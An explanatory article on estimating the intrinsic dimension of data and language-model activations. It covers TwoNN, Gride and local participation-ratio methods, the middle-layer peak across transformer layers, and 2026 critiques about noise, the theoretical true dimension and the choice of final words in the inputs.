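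Suppose the points near a given point lie evenly in d dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball with 1/x of that radius has x^(−d) of the volume, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x^(−d). The density of the points cancels out. The average of ln μ is 1/d, which gives the estimate

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ,

where N is the number of points and the sum runs over all of them. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), so it is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred.

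For example, if five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.0, the logarithms add up to 2.25 and the estimate is 5/2.25 = 2.2. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) replaces N with N − 1, which makes the estimator unbiased under the model's assumptions and lowers this estimate to 1.8. The standard error is about d/√N, so five points are too few for either figure to be reliable, but with 10,000 points the error is about 1% of the estimate.

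The original method instead fits a straight line to −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the share of ratios up to μ, and uses the slope as its estimate of the dimension. With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube with opposite faces joined, and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme values, they estimated 6.05. Discarding the largest 10% of the ratios raised that estimate to 22.16, and they made discarding them a standard step.

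### Noise at short distances

Noise inflates the estimate when it is comparable in size to the distances between neighbours. Suppose 1,000 points lie at random on a flat unit square. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.016. Noise with standard deviation 0.0005 in each of 20 other directions separates two points by about 0.003, which has little effect on the estimate. With 50,000 points, the typical nearest-neighbour distance on the square is only 0.002. The closest neighbours then differ largely in the noise directions, and the estimate rises well above 2, the dimension of the square.

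Facco and colleagues saw this in a similar simulation, where the estimate levelled off at 2 with around 1,000 points and rose as they added more. More data can therefore move the estimate further from the dimension a researcher wants. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes and looking for a plateau.

The noise in the running example is much stronger. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would give an estimate between 100 and 200 at N = 5,000, far above the three signal dimensions. The estimate would still be far below the 1,000 dimensions that the noisy cloud fills, because nearest-neighbour methods underestimate high dimensions.

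Gride, an estimator proposed by Denti and colleagues, compares more distant neighbours without discarding any points. Going from the k-th neighbour to the 2k-th doubles the number of points inside the ball, so in d dimensions the radius should grow by a factor of about 2^(1/d). If the distances are 10 and 14.1, for example, the dimension is about ln 2 / ln 1.41, or about 2. Gride uses the exact distribution of the ratio of the two distances instead of this approximation.

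One test of the method used 5,000 points along a spiral with added noise. The true dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99. Comparing the 100th and 200th neighbours gave 2.70, the 250th and 500th gave 1.56, and the 750th and 1,500th gave 0.997. The last estimate is correct, but the four values show no plateau, so a researcher who did not know the true dimension would have little reason to choose the last one.

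Chun and colleagues instead measure the participation ratio inside small neighbourhoods. For each point, they compute a corrected participation ratio from only the points within a chosen radius, then average over all the neighbourhoods. The linear and intrinsic dimensions nearly agree in a small neighbourhood. For example, the participation ratio of evenly spaced points is 2 on a full circle, 1.37 on half a circle, and 1.03 on an arc of 57 degrees.

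They tested this with a simulated population in which unit α responds to a d-dimensional input x with sin(x·w_α + b_α) plus noise, where w_α and b_α are random. With many units, the true intrinsic dimension is d. TwoNN substantially overestimated it at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3. The corrected local estimate approached d as the neighbourhood radius shrank to the smallest allowed, which leaves at least four points in a neighbourhood. Without the correction for small samples, the local estimate was too low. In recordings from a macaque's primary visual cortex, where the true dimension is unknown, the corrected estimate was much smaller than TwoNN's.

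Like the global version, the local estimator needs two measurements of every input to remove noise.

### A peak in the middle layers

Studies of language models have found a consistent pattern in these estimates across layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) analysed five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They drew sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from three collections of text and took the last token's activation for 10,000 sequences at a time. They used Gride and chose k by looking for a plateau.

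The estimates were on the order of 10, although the activations had 4,096 coordinates. In four models, they rose from about the sixth or seventh of 32 layers and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth model, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words kept the estimates low throughout. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. The peak roughly coincided with the layers where probes for syntax and meaning began to work well. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replicated the peak in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, which covered six models, three of them new.

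Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase in which the model builds abstract representations of the text. Two papers from 2026 question whether the estimates measure intrinsic dimension.

### The true dimension may be zero

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, start from the mathematical definition. The dimension at a point x is the limit of

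ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r

as r shrinks to zero, where μ(B(x, r)) is the probability that an activation lies within distance r of x. On a smooth surface, this probability shrinks like r², so the limit is 2.

A language model has a finite vocabulary and each prompt has a finite length, so the possible prompts are countable, and so are the possible activations in any layer. Each activation that can occur has a fixed probability p > 0, so a ball centered on it always has probability at least p. As the radius r shrinks, ln r goes to minus infinity while the numerator stays bounded, so the limit is zero. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this argument to images, because they regard the light in a scene as continuous and its digital storage as a technical approximation.

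Their other argument also applies to images. Most network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a map cannot turn a curve into a surface, so the true dimension can fall from one layer to the next but cannot rise. The estimates, however, rise in the early layers of many networks. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only for inputs of limited size, so for networks that use it the argument holds only for those inputs.

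Schulte and Rügamer also simulated balls of known dimension with 5,000 points each, and found that TwoNN and a related method underestimated the dimension by more as it increased. Researchers often treat such estimates as lower bounds that can still be compared between layers. Schulte and Rügamer reject such comparisons, because an estimate that rises between layers where the true dimension cannot rise doesn't have a consistent bias.

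To find out what the estimators do respond to, they analysed 10,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to the first and the 64th neighbour grew by similar amounts, which moved the ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. The number of coordinates stayed the same across layers, and the average cosine similarity between activations hardly changed, so neither explains the pattern. The lengths of the activation vectors grew along with the distances.

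Growth in length alone does not explain the higher estimates, because scaling every distance by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. Distances of 10 and 11 have a ratio of 1.1, and so do 30 and 33. Adding 20 to the original distances gives 30 and 31, which lowers the ratio to 1.03 and roughly triples the estimated dimension. New variation spread over many directions has a similar effect, because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance between points.

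The entropy of the eigenvalues fits this explanation. It rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, closely resembling the profile of the estimated dimension. Schulte and Rügamer found the same resemblance in image models. They conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how variance is distributed over linear directions, which the entropy rank measures more directly.

Both their theoretical results concern the limit of zero distance, but researchers always measure at finite distances. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001. TwoNN gives a dimension of about 1, because the width is much smaller than the distance between neighbours. If a layer stretches the width 10,000-fold, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 both times, but the higher estimate reflects a real change, since the points now vary as much across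 the strip as along it.

### The same words at the end

The other criticism concerns the choice of inputs. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, cut each off at a noun, and recorded the activation at that noun. They varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000 while keeping the number of passages fixed. They then ran Gride at six scales, where k, the rank of the more distant of the two neighbours it compares, ranged from 16 to 512.

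Activations for the same final word usually lie close together, even in different contexts. With 50 nouns, each has 200 passages, so an activation's 128 nearest neighbours can all come from passages ending in the same noun. The estimate then measures how a word's activation varies with its context. With 250 nouns, each has only 40 passages, so at least 89 of the 128 neighbours must come from passages ending in other nouns, and the estimate measures how the activations for different words are arranged.

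With N passages, the switch begins when the number of different nouns reaches N/k, which is 78 for k = 128. Estimates fell as the number of nouns increased to that point, then rose with more nouns until the effect levelled off. The switch occurred at the predicted point at every scale in Qwen3 8B, and Osman and colleagues found the same pattern in seven other models, with another neighbour-based estimator and with a mixture of word types.

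This changed the result of a comparison between nouns and prepositions. In ordinary text, nouns had much higher estimates at k = 128 in nearly every layer. But the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns, with fewer than four passages each on average, and only 43 prepositions, with about 230 each. The noun estimate therefore reflected differences between words, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected differences between uses of the same word. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

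The switch can also occur between layers. In the last layers of Qwen3 8B, activations with the same final word were less tightly grouped, and the share of neighbours with the same word fell to 20–40% for the most varied sets. Datasets close to the switch showed a second, sharper peak in these layers, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. Cheng and colleagues found a smaller late peak in their models. Their sequences ended at arbitrary points, so common words must have recurred as final tokens. Some of that peak could therefore have the same cause.

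A related effect may influence comparisons between kinds of text. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimension of each text from the activations of its tokens. Scientific texts averaged about 8 and fiction about 10.5. They take this as evidence that models find scientific writing simpler to represent. However, the estimate also rose with lexical diversity and fell with repetition between sentences, and scientific texts tend to repeat their terms. Comparing texts with the same degree of repetition would show how much of the difference remains.

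### Comparing estimates at a stated scale

Despite these criticisms, a neighbour-based estimate can be useful even if it isn't the true dimension. At a fixed k and N, it describes how quickly the number of neighbours around an activation grows with distance, and researchers can compare this between layers or datasets. Osman and colleagues accept such comparisons when both sets of activations are in the same regime. Researchers can check this by comparing the number of different final words with N/k. Osman and colleagues also found the middle-layer peak in both regimes, so differences in final words are unlikely to explain it.

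Baroni and colleagues varied sentence structure while holding lexical diversity constant. They wrote sentences with four clauses joined either by "and", as in "the blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", or by "that", which nests each clause inside the one before it. The two versions otherwise used the same words, including the final word. In all six models, TwoNN gave similar estimates for both versions in the early layers. From a later point, usually near the middle-layer peak, the estimates were higher for the "that" version.

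Another pair of conditions had relative clauses at the end of the sentence or in the middle, where people find them harder to process. The harder sentences had higher estimates in the layers before the peak, but the difference disappeared or reversed after it. Baroni and colleagues compare the profiles across layers rather than the absolute values, which largely followed input length.

This defence works for comparisons but helps little with counting the dimensions of a single concept. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 activations for each day of the week and applies TwoNN. The nearest neighbours of a Monday will usually be other Mondays, so the estimate reflects how the activation for "Monday" varies with context rather than how the seven days are arranged. Using more than 1,000 neighbours brings in other days, but seven separate clusters do not form a continuous curve. For concepts with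 few values, the arrangement of the class means and the effects of moving activations between them are more informative than distances between neighbours.
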